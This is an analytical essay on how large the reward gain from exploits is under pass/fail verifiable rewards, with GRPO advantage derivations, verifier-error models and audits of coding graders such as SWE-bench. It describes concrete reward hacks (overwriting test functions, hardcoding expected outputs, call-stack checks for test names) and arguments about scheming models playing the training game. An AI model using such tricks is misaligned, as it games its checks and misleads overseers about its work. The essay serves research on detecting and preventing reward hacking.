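# Whether reward exploits give tiny or large gains under pass/fail rewards

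## Pass/fail rewards, exploits and the assumption of a small gain

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model is trained using a program that checks each answer and returns the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For example, a model might be given a programming problem that it cannot solve. It writes a program that fails the tests, and the reward is 0. If the model can also overwrite the function that runs the tests, it can submit a program no better than the last on its next attempt, along with a test function that returns immediately without checking anything. No test fails, so the reward is 1.

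*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes training on coding tasks with this loophole. Most of the tricks that appeared were about as crude as the one above. Some responses checked only the simple cases shown in the problem statement. Others contained tests that matched the model's own wrong solution, printed the test values without comparing them with anything, or defined a comparison helper that raises no error when two values differ.

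The size of the gain from such a trick matters to a family of arguments about AI systems and restrictions. These arguments usually assume a very small gain, where the system gets round a rule and does slightly better than it would have through honest work. In the episode above, the gain was the whole range of the reward. Which case better describes real training is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining a few terms.

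### The terms

The model being trained is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible response. An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt at one task, ending in a reward. Training samples many episodes from the policy, then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses that scored above a baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely. An episode's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline, and it determines how strongly training reinforces that episode. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, computes advantages by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task and dividing by their spread, a step known as *group normalization*.

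The *verifier* is the automatic check that sets the reward, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. Under a *pass/fail reward*, also called a "binary verifiable reward", a response earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. A program that fails one test in fifty therefore earns 0, the same as an empty file.

An *exploit* is a way to get the verifier to accept a response without doing the intended task. An *accepted error* is a wrong response that the verifier passes, which most papers call a false positive. A program with an ordinary bug that no test covers is an accepted error but not an exploit. Training still reinforces it, so *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats every false positive as an "exploitable shortcut".

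An exploit can also accompany a correct answer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* has a separate category for responses that overwrite the test function even though their program passes the real evaluation. The exploit adds no reward in these cases, because the program would have scored 1 without it. The *gain in an episode* is therefore the reward with the exploit minus the reward the honest attempt would have earned in that episode. Under a pass/fail reward, this gain can only be 1, 0 or −1, where −1 means the tampering caused a program that would have passed to fail.

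Under other reward schemes, an exploit can give a small gain. A *graded reward* has many possible values, such as the share of tests passed or a score from 1 to 10. A *learned reward* comes from a trained model, often a language model acting as judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge marks answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the score from a separate reference panel improved much less. An exploit in such a scheme may earn undeserved credit for one criterion, and later for another, so a policy can learn it gradually. A pass/fail verifier gives no partial credit within a single episode.

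### Restrictions, and a system that looks for ways round them

The background to the small-gain arguments predates training with pass/fail rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, a proposed design rule for advanced AI, is that the human operators and the system should by design never come into conflict. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, illustrates it with a system that is not ready to act on the Internet. The designers should first think about how to build a system that would do nothing there even if it had access. They should then cut the connection as a fallback, like a nuclear plant's containment shell, which nobody plans to use.

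If designers let a system search for a way out and rely on it finding none, the search may still cover strategies they never thought of. According to Arbital, even a failed search of this kind is a design error. The site also acknowledges that nobody knows how to implement the principle in full, because searches that people want tend to contain searches that they don't. For example, a sufficiently capable system looking for ways to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

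A verifier is a modest restriction of the same sort, meant to keep wrong programs from being rewarded. Whether a model looks for ways around it depends on the kind of system the model is. Two arguments reach different conclusions about this, and both tend to assume that the gain from getting around the verifier is tiny.

### The maximizer takes any positive gain

An expected-utility maximizer is an idealized agent that assigns each outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose honest work has an expected value of *p*, and the same work plus defeating a restriction has an expected value of *p* + ε, where ε already accounts for the effort and the risk of punishment. The agent then defeats the restriction whenever ε is above zero, regardless of its size.

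Arbital's *Mild optimization* applies this reasoning to a goal that is itself pass/fail. The agent's utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same kind of goal, with a cauldron that is either full or empty, and remarks how harmless it looks. The agent has reason to continue after painting one car, because the world is uncertain and the agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always makes success a little more certain, the agent keeps using energy until none is left.

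The gain in that example is only 0.0009, even though the goal is all-or-nothing, because the honest plan was already almost certain to succeed. In the coding episode, the honest attempt was almost certain to fail, so an exploit could gain much more. The size of the gain under a pass/fail reward therefore depends on how likely honest work is to succeed.

The remedies also depend on the gain being small. A satisficing agent accepts any plan above a threshold, say an expected utility of 0.95. It therefore has no reason to prefer an extreme plan that scores 0.9999 over one that scores 0.999, though, as Arbital points out, the rule does not exclude the extreme plan either. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, aims for a random outcome in, for example, the top 1% rather than the single best one. Both ideas weaken the incentive to pursue tiny gains. But if honest work succeeds 2% of the time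 and an exploit always works, only the exploit clears the satisficer's threshold, so the satisficer has the same reason to cheat as a maximizer.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* covers what happens after someone closes a loophole. If a system ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty for X, the next-best option may be a close variant of X that the penalty misses. In the article's example, a system meant to produce human happiness plans to administer heroin, then switches to cocaine after its designers add a penalty of 100 units for heroin. The argument requires the substitute to rank above honest behaviour, but the article doesn't specify the margin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to think the margin could be wide, because the banned behaviour was probably of high value to the maximizer. A close substitute may keep most of that value.

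### Gradient training may miss a small one

A trained policy does not compare all possible plans. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes reward as a signal that reinforces the thoughts and decisions that led to it, so a trained policy need not be a reward maximizer. An exploit that the policy never tries does not change the policy, however large its reward would have been.

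An exploit that the policy tries only occasionally, for a tiny gain, has little effect on the slope of expected reward. If the policy uses the exploit with probability *q* and works honestly otherwise, and the exploit earns *g* more reward on average, expected reward is the honest level plus *qg*. If one parameter controls *q* through the usual logistic function, the slope of expected reward along that parameter is *q*(1 − *q*)*g*. With *q* at one in a thousand and *g* at 0.0009, the gap between the two pink-car plans, the slope is about 0.0000009. With *g* at 1, it is about 0.001, more than a thousand times steeper.

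Noise makes the smaller gain even harder to detect. Two plans that succeed 99.9% and 99.99% of the time both get a reward of 1 on almost every attempt, and it takes roughly 1,400 attempts with each before the true difference equals even one standard error. A gain of 1 shows up in a single pair of attempts. The smaller slope is still positive, so it could add up with enough training.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses how strongly training responds to such differences, using the term "slack". The report asks whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Training with low slack pushes hard towards maximum reward, while training with high slack can still produce models that earn somewhat less than they could. Carlsmith says that some of his arguments appeal to "possibly-quite-small differences in the amount of reward", and that their force depends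 on how sensitive training is to them. He guesses, with little confidence, that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has more slack than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. However, he is comparing different kinds of model, such as one that cooperates with training to gain power later and one that does not, rather than estimating how much an exploit earns on a task.

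Cotra (2022) comes closer to the question in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines a capable model, Alex, whose reward comes largely from human evaluators. Alex can be straightforwardly honest, or it can "play the training game" by making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and disregarding their intent where the two conflict. Cotra argues that honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game. If the training data contain even a few situations in which deception earns more reward, the best overall strategy is to play the game and watch for them.

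Some people replied to her that gradient descent might settle on honesty even if playing the training game earned somewhat more reward. She finds it brittle to rely on training that is powerful enough to produce a transformative model and yet favours a strategy that "predictably and consistently gets less reward". Her reply depends largely on the word "consistently", because a difference that appears in every episode, always in the same direction, is easier for training to pick up than one with the same average that comes from rare wins.

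However, training could also reinforce rare exploits. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers exploiting security holes, for example by changing the evaluators' software so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. She calls such actions more speculative than softer manipulation and says opportunities for them may be quite rare. But if Alex tried one, even as exploration, the resulting update would reinforce whatever motivated the attempt, unless people discovered and penalized it. Such an exploit could add almost nothing to average reward across training and still decide the outcome of every episode in which it occurs.

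*Wrong the Same Way* describes a version of this dispute in recent work on verifiers. One camp holds that training is robust to errors the verifier accepts and that a model's cheating comes from the base model, the one that training started from. The paper cites Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that verifier noise of up to 20% left validation reward within one point of clean training. The experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* complicate this view. Because all prompts share one set of parameters, each prompt where a shortcut works can reinforce it. The model hacked more when the shortcut applied more widely, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, although the direction of the overall drift depended on the size of the training steps. So how widely an exploit applies may matter as much as the reward it earns on one occasion.

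### An assumption with two jobs

None of these texts states that real exploits earn only slightly more than honest work. The small gain is an assumption in the arguments, and it belongs to no particular author. The argument about the maximizer works even with a tiny gain, so it also works with a large one. The reassuring argument about gradient training works only if the gain is small. If an exploit raises the reward from 0 to 1, training strongly reinforces it in any policy that happens to sample it, so the argument is reassuring only about exploits that the policy never tries.

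Some evidence suggests that exploits cluster where the gain is large. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model occasionally passed tests in agentic coding environments by returning the expected values directly, and less often by modifying the tests. This typically happened after several failed attempts at a general solution, when another honest attempt would probably have failed too. The card describes a finished model's behavior, so it does not show what training had rewarded, but that behavior fits the opening episode far better than it fits the pink car.

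The gain from an exploit is hard to measure because nobody observes the honest attempt it replaced. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, earlier studies usually lack the true reward even for the response the model did give, and infer cheating from held-out tests and other indirect signs. One substitute for the missing attempt is the *honest pass rate*, the chance that the policy passes a given task by attempting it as intended. An exploit that always works gains 98 percentage points if the honest pass rate is 2%, but only two if it is 98%. If only one task in a hundred has a loophole, the average gain over the training set is a hundred times smaller in either case, while a single episode in which cheating turns a failure into a pass still shows a gain of 1. The same exploit can therefore show a large or small gain, depending on the honest pass rate and on whether the gain is measured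 for one episode, for one task or across the training set.

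## Formal analysis: four ways to measure the gain

Suppose a model can attempt a coding task honestly or use an exploit. An honest attempt passes with probability *p*, the honest pass rate, and an exploit passes with probability *e*. The exploit's gain could mean its gain in a single episode, its expected gain on the task, its average gain over the training set, or the advantage that the training algorithm assigns to it. Only the advantage directly enters the update to the model.

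### Episodes, tasks and the training set

The expected gain on a task is *e* − *p*, the exploit's pass rate minus the pass rate of honest work. On an easy task where honest work passes 98% of the time and the exploit 99%, the expected gain is 0.01. On a hard task where honest work passes 2% of the time and the exploit 95%, it is 0.93.

Even the gain of 0.01 is an average over episodes in which the reward changes by a full point or not at all. If the two kinds of attempt succeed or fail independently, the exploit turns a failure into a pass in about 2% of episodes on the easy task, turns a pass into a failure in about 1%, and makes no difference in the other 97%. This is relevant to Cotra's argument about strategies that "consistently" get less reward, because a graded reward could give the exploit an extra 0.01 in every episode, while a pass/fail reward can only give it a rare full point,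 partly offset by rare losses.

The average over the training set can hide a large gain on a few tasks. If 30 of 1,000 tasks have a loophole, the exploit always works, and the honest pass rate on those 30 is 0.4, then the expected gain is 0.6 on each exploitable task but only 30 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.018 averaged over all tasks. A team that watched only the average reward would see it rise by less than two percentage points, even though the policy exploits all 30 loopholes.

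The average gain is 0.018 only if the policy limits the exploit to the 30 tasks where it works. If the policy cannot distinguish those tasks from the other 970 and uses the exploit on all of them, it passes 3% of tasks. With an honest pass rate of 0.4 on every task, its average reward is then 0.37 lower than it would be without the exploit.

*Wrong the Same Way* derives a condition of the same form for models whose parameters are shared across prompts. To leading order, training makes a wrong answer more likely when the share of prompts that accept it exceeds the policy's average pass rate, and less likely when the share is lower. The share is weighted toward prompts where the wrong answer is likely and where an update carries over strongly. With a share of 0.03 and a pass rate of 0.4, training makes the wrong answer less likely. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer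 can become more likely early on and less likely later.

The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that the paper's own models violate, so the experiments matter more. A small transformer learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts, with a verifier that also accepted one planted wrong answer per prompt. Before reinforcement learning, these wrong answers made up about 13% of the responses that earned reward. That share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each planted answer on only one prompt. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the final share averaged 16%, with a standard error of five percentage points, and the median run finished at 11%. At this step size, accepting the same wrong answer on every prompt prevented the sharp decline but did not clearly increase the share.

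A language model can often detect from the prompt or the files whether a loophole is present, so its behaviour probably falls between selective and indiscriminate cheating. The more selectively the model cheats, the closer its average gain is to 0.018, and the less the 970 sound tasks discourage the exploit.

### The advantage of a passing episode

GRPO samples a group of *G* attempts at one task. If *k* of them pass, the rewards have mean *k*/*G* and standard deviation √((*k*/*G*)(1 − *k*/*G*)). A passing attempt earns 1, which is 1 − *k*/*G* above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*). The same steps give a failing attempt an advantage of −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both derive these formulas in terms of the group's pass rate.

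The table below gives the values for a group of 16 attempts. Its last column shows the advantage under variants of the algorithm that subtract the mean but don't divide by the spread.

| Passes among 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of a pass, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 | no passes |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
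| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

The formula depends only on how many attempts in the group passed, not on *e* or *p*, so an exploit gets the same advantage as any honest pass in its group. The reward an honest attempt would have earned affects this advantage only through the other attempts in the group, whose results show roughly how often the policy passes.

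When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, ran into this problem when they trained models to recover from corrupted reasoning, because the models almost never recovered early in training. Zhou and colleagues put the chance of at least one success in a group at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. For 16 attempts, this is 28% when *p* is 0.02 and 1.6% when *p* is 0.001. They consider the formula optimistic because attempts at the same question tend to fail in similar ways.

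When such a group contains a single exploit, training reinforces only that exploit. Suppose the honest pass rate is 0.001, and the policy tries an exploit in one of every hundred attempts, which always works. About 15% of groups then contain an exploit, roughly nine times as many as contain an honest success. In most of those groups, the exploit is the only pass, so it gets an advantage of 3.87, while each of the 15 honest failures gets −0.26.

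An exploit gains little on an easy task. If 14 honest attempts and one exploit pass and one attempt fails, each of the 15 passes gets 0.26. If the last attempt also passes, all 16 get zero. An exploit that sometimes fails does much worse on such a task, because a single failure alongside 15 passes gets −3.87.

Zhou and colleagues call the shrinking of positive advantages "advantage contraction", and they observed it when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Because of this effect, training changes the policy little on tasks it has mastered, whether it passes them honestly or by cheating. Once every attempt at a task uses a reliable exploit, all of them pass and all the advantages are 0, so the reward no longer changes the policy on that task. An honest attempt that succeeded would only earn the same reward as the exploits.

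### Small gains and rare gains

The expected push on a behaviour depends on both how often the policy samples it and how large an advantage it gets. A gain can therefore have a weak effect because it is small or because it is rare. For example, an advantage of 3.87 has little effect if the episode almost never happens.

For all passing episodes taken together, the product of frequency and advantage is √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the overall pass rate on the task, whatever mixture of honest work and exploits produced it. *When Right Meets Wrong* states this identity, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the size of the expected update on a task scales with the same factor. It peaks at 0.5 when half the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 0.01 it is 0.10, and at 0.001 it is 0.03. Without division by the spread, the corresponding values are 0.25, 0.0099 and 0.001. Normalization therefore helps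 rare successes far more than common ones, but a rare success still moves the policy less on average than a common one. (Under a graded reward, the same division can enlarge a small difference in score.)

For a policy that uses an exploit with probability *q*, the slope worked out earlier was *q*(1 − *q*) times the gain, which here is *e* − *p*. The push on the exploit itself is this slope after normalization, which in a large group divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qe*.

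Suppose the policy uses the exploit once in a thousand attempts on both the easy task, where the gain is 0.01, and the hard task, where it is 0.93. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.14 on both tasks, because their pass rates of 98% and 2% are equally far from 50%. Normalization therefore multiplies both pushes by about seven, and the push on the hard task is still about 90 times the push on the easy one.

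Suppose the policy now uses the exploit in half of its attempts at the easy task but still in only one in a thousand at the hard task. The normalized push is then about 0.021 on the easy task and 0.0065 on the hard one. The gain on the easy task is tiny, but its push is about three times as large because the policy uses the exploit so often there. If use on the hard task also rose to one half, the push there would be about 0.47, more than 20 times that on the easy task. A low average gain early in training can therefore come from an exploit that is worth little, or from one that the policy has barely begun to use and whose push could grow much larger.

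### Random errors and reliable exploits

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to the gain from an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a common way to model errors, in which the verifier has one probability of accepting a wrong response and another of rejecting a correct one. On average, a correct response then earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a wrong response earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference, 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is called Youden's index. The group baseline subtracts the reward that correct and wrong responses share, leaving this difference as the training signal.

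With a false-acceptance rate of 5% and no false rejections, correct responses keep 95% of their lead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO on this basis and finds that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of the index. The probability of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero if the index is positive, but wrong solutions come to dominate if it is negative, meaning that the verifier does worse than chance. Errors that leave the index positive change only the speed of learning. In experiments that varied the noise level, the direction of learning also switched when the index crossed zero.

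The calculation assumes that every wrong response has the same small chance of being accepted, but an exploit is a wrong response, or a family of them, that the verifier accepts nearly every time. Suppose 5% of a policy's wrong responses share a trick that always works, and the verifier rejects the other 95%. The false-acceptance rate is again 5%, but responses that use the trick score a full point more than every other wrong response and the same as correct ones, so the relevant index for the exploit is zero.

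### Correct answers and errors with the same reward

When an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward, there is one idealized case in which training leaves their relative odds unchanged. Many training set-ups add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from. *Wrong the Same Way* restates a known result that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and this penalty keeps the starting model's odds between any two responses with equal reward. Training to that point filters out rejected responses but doesn't change the proportions among accepted ones. If 10% of the starting model's accepted responses to a prompt were errors, 10% of the trained policy's accepted responses will be too.

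Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that repeated GRPO steps with a KL penalty converge to a higher success rate than the reference model's. If the verifier accepts exploits, they also count as successes, so the proof guarantees a higher acceptance rate but doesn't establish what share of the accepted answers is correct.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how the mixture changes as training follows the gradient of the reward. They find that the share of errors can grow even though errors and correct responses receive the same reward.

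Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses, which are a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient step raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability, because the policy samples a common response more often and so collects more reinforcement for it. The log of the ratio between the error's probability and the correct response's probability then changes at the rate

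(1 − *a*)(*P*(error) − *P*(correct)),

where *a* is the total probability of acceptance. If the error has probability 0.3 and the correct response 0.2, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in favour of the error. Swap the two probabilities and the correct response gains at the same rate. *Wrong the Same Way* has the same formula for two equally rewarded responses in a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, and describes the pattern as rich-get-richer. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the same phrase for the way in which the strategies a model explores first can decide which solution it learns.

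In a neural network the responses share parameters, and the general condition has to take that into account. For each of the three groups of responses, Moya and his co-authors take the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make its responses more likely. Write *c* for the direction of the correct responses, *w* for that of the wrong but accepted ones and *r* for that of the rejected ones, and let *h* be the share of errors among accepted responses. At the current policy, *h* grows if and only if

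(*w* − *c*) · (*c* − *r*) + *h*‖*w* − *c*‖² > 0.

The term with *h* is the "hack bias". Errors push the reward gradient towards more errors, in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The term is never negative, and for fixed directions it increases with *h*, so errors can reinforce their own growth. The other term is the "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses, and negative when that change favours correct responses over errors.

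In the three-response example, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*h*, so errors gain only when they make up more than half of the accepted responses. This threshold depends on where the rejected responses lie. The paper shows this in a simulation with eight prompts and 16 responses of each kind per prompt. One feature separated the accepted responses, with errors centred at +1 and correct responses at −1. Errors began as 30% of accepted responses, which made the hack bias 1.2.

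With rejected responses centred at +0.5, nearer the errors, the leakage was −3 and correctness rose along with reward. At −0.5, nearer the correct responses, the leakage was −1, the share of errors grew, and correctness rose at first and then fell. At −1.5, the leakage was +1 and correctness fell after a brief rise. All three runs started with the same acceptance rate and share of errors.

This suggests how a tie between responses can coexist with a large gain for a strategy. A correct answer ties with the exploit, but attempting the task honestly produces both passes and failures, so its average reward is *p*. A failed honest attempt often resembles a successful one more than it resembles an exploit, so when training makes the failures less likely, it also makes some of the successes less likely. If failed and successful attempts pull the parameters the same way with respect to the choice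 between honest work and cheating, the leakage is zero and the condition holds for any positive share of errors.

Correct responses can become more common even as errors make up a growing share of accepted responses, if acceptance rises enough to outweigh the shift towards errors. With rejected responses at −0.5, correctness rose throughout the recorded run if errors started at 10% of accepted responses, and fell throughout if they started at 50%.

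The analysis assumes exact gradients, a fixed verifier and no false rejections, and the growth condition applies only at the current policy. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, to test whether the pattern holds in ordinary training. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair from a rule table and write out the resulting 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint passed without solving the task.

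The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of demonstrations: 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% ended in a wrong digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with only 320 sampled responses per run and no KL penalty. On test prompts, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five runs moved in the same direction. A different mixture, with 20% rejected demonstrations, gave nearly the same result, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

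The collapse was fast partly because of the set-up. The model had already learned to copy the hint, and errors outnumbered correct responses from the start, so the experiment shows how a known exploit grows but not how a model discovers one. As a strategy, copying also earned more than the alternative rather than just matching it. At the start, 61% of responses were either correct or rejected, and half of these passed. If these responses count as the alternative, copying reliably raised the expected reward by about 0.5. That figure depends on the demonstrations, which had taught the model to get the last digit wrong.

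Another of their results limits what anyone can learn about the gain from training logs. A record of prompts, responses and rewards looks the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or mostly errors, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can reliably detect the errors. Outside information about correctness can distinguish the two cases. When the researchers audited accepted responses and used the labels to steer the updates away from errors, the same starting model reached 97.2% correctness, or 95.2% when they audited only a quarter of the accepted responses.

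### When the gain changes during training

So far *e* and *p* have stayed fixed, but both can change as the model learns. The behavioral selection model, a hypothesis about how reinforcement learning shapes a model's reasoning, starts from the idea that patterns of thought correlated with high reward become more common over training. A habit that merely accompanies successful exploits could therefore become more common along with them.

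*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. It divides episodes into reward-seeking ones, in which the AI system reasons about how to get reward, and all others. The "skill gap" is the expected reward of the reward-seeking episodes minus that of the others. It has the same form as *e* − *p*, but reward-seeking need not involve cheating, since the system might work out what the grader will reward and produce it.

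The toy model resembles replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how types with higher payoffs spread through a population. Under the pure replicator rule, the log-odds of one type against another change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. An exploit that starts in one episode in a thousand would therefore reach half of episodes in about seven units of time if its gain is 0.93, and in about 690 if its gain is 0.01. The exploit spreads in both cases, but the smaller gain leaves far more time for something else to change.

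In the toy model, the policy gets better at both kinds of episode with practice, and it improves faster at each kind the more often it samples it. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with a skill advantage and the ordinary approach does not catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough. By the same reasoning, an exploit with a gain of 0.93 on the first day of training may have almost no gain later if the honest pass rate climbs quickly, and a policy that has rarely sampled the exploit by then may never adopt it. If honest attempts keep failing, the gain stays large.

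Training on many environments complicates this. The post's main hypothesis is that diversity favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking starts with an average advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and in the simulations this relationship is close to linear on a log-log plot. If the same applies to exploits, a general habit, such as working out how a grader works, would have an advantage over any single trick. A trick that works on 30 of 1,000 tasks has an average gain of 0.018, while a habit that finds a different loophole in each of several hundred tasks would have a much larger one.

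No experiment has tested any of this. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that practice in one kind of reasoning never improves the other, and proposes tests in language models whose skill gaps and starting habits researchers can set deliberately. The toy model also ignores penalties for long reasoning. One commenter asked for such a penalty, arguing that if reward-seeking depends on the same local skill as ordinary work and adds little to it, training should not reinforce the extra reasoning. This objection matters more when the gain is small. A penalty of 0.01 in reward would cancel the exploit's advantage on the easy task and leave 0.92 of it on the hard one.

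## Audits of graders: how often a wrong answer can earn full reward

An exploit gains a lot on a task only if the verifier accepts a wrong answer and an honest attempt would probably fail. Researchers have audited verifiers for both conditions, mostly on coding tasks like those in the SWE-bench benchmark. Each task comes from a real issue in an open-source repository. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its patch earns 1 only if every test passes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that task collections usually check only that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the human-written fix, known as the gold patch. That check doesn't show that a wrong patch would fail, or that a different correct patch would pass.

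### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked whether wrong patches could pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had three rounds to write patches that were meant to be wrong but pass the tests, and in the later rounds it could use the logs of its failed attempts. Rajan's pipeline ran each patch against the project's own tests in a container. At least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%).

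This figure was based on the assumption that every patch written to be wrong was wrong. Rajan later compared the passing patches with the gold patches, partly by running both on the same inputs, and found that on three of the 14 tasks the only passing patches were correct fixes. That lowered the rate to 22.4%. Some of the remaining patches are blatant exploits. One inspects the call stack for the names of two test functions and changes its behaviour only inside them. Another handles only a property named "bar", because the test uses that name. Others are closer to ordinary mistakes, and the rate falls to 16.3% if only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks count. It falls to 8.2% if a patch must also fail on an input that the issue describes.

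The rate also depends on the attacker. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found wrong patches that passed for 28 of the 49 tasks (57%) when it could see 30 lines of the gold patch. Without those lines, which a policy in training would not have, the rate was 32.0%. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so these percentages are not good estimates for the whole benchmark.

In R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, patches from a single round of attack passed on four of 16 usable tasks (25%). Rajan had not stored these patches and could recheck them only from the model's descriptions of its strategies. According to those descriptions, the passing patches on at least one of the four tasks behaved the same as the gold patch.

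Other audits start from patches that have already passed and count how many are wrong. In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent writes new tests for requirements that a passing patch may violate. A new test counts only if the gold patch passes it and a second agent agrees that the task requires the behaviour being tested. Zhang and colleagues count a passing patch as wrong if two models label it incorrect and a script shows that it broke something that worked before. *Veritas* (2026) takes a simpler approach for DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written from scratch. It removes one piece of the gold patch and runs the verifier on the rest.

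| Audit | What it checked | Accepted a wrong answer, or was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified tasks, first attacker | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| Rajan | DeepSWE 1.1 tasks | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Rajan | Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| *Veritas* | DeepSWE tasks, incomplete gold patch | 36 of 106 (34.0%) |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing runs on SWE-bench Verified | 61 of 805 (7.6%) |
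| Yao and colleagues | Passing runs on DeepSWE | 1,240 of 2,848 (43.5%) |
| Rajan | Passing patches on DeepSWE 1.1 | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distinct passing patches on SWE-Gym, a training set | 26.1% of 1,854 |

The 43.5% and 0.9% figures for passing work on DeepSWE come from different models and runs, but much of the gap is probably due to differences in what the audits count as wrong. Rajan probed 1,344 patches, and 542 (40%) behaved differently from the gold patch on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the patches probed. That figure is therefore a lower bound, and the 43.5% includes many patches that a stricter reviewer might excuse.

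Most of the audits of passing work also count honest mistakes, such as a patch that overlooks a required case. Weak tests that pass these mistakes raise the honest pass rate, so they can reduce the gain from an exploit as well as make one possible.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested verifiers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see where it goes wrong. Three toy verifiers accepted between 56% and 87% of wrong responses, but Ray had planted their bugs, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are. The result for math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, is more informative. Math-verify accepted only 10 of 60 wrong responses (17%), but all ten were of one kind, which it accepted every time. It is debatable whether those ten were wrong, because they contained the right value and failed only Ray's stricter rule that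 the value be marked as the final answer.

Repairing a weak verifier is also difficult. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for eight hackable tasks, and a model judge concluded that the new tests blocked every exploit on seven of them. Running the tests confirmed only one repair. In another run, 65 of 105 generated tests failed on the gold patch. If a developer added such tests without checking them, the verifier would reject correct work.

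### Correct patches that fail

A test that rejects correct work increases the expected gain from an exploit without changing the exploit's reward. Suppose a policy writes a correct fix in 70% of attempts and an exploit always passes. With fair tests, the expected gain from cheating is 0.3. If the tests also require a function name that isn't in the issue, correct fixes that use another name fail too. The pass rate without cheating falls towards zero and the expected gain rises towards 1, even though the policy is as good at programming as before.

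OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make the code-checking tool pylint read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a solution that puts the same logic elsewhere fails with an import error before any test runs. In another task, the tests cover three bugs in the mathematics library sympy, but only one of them is in the description.

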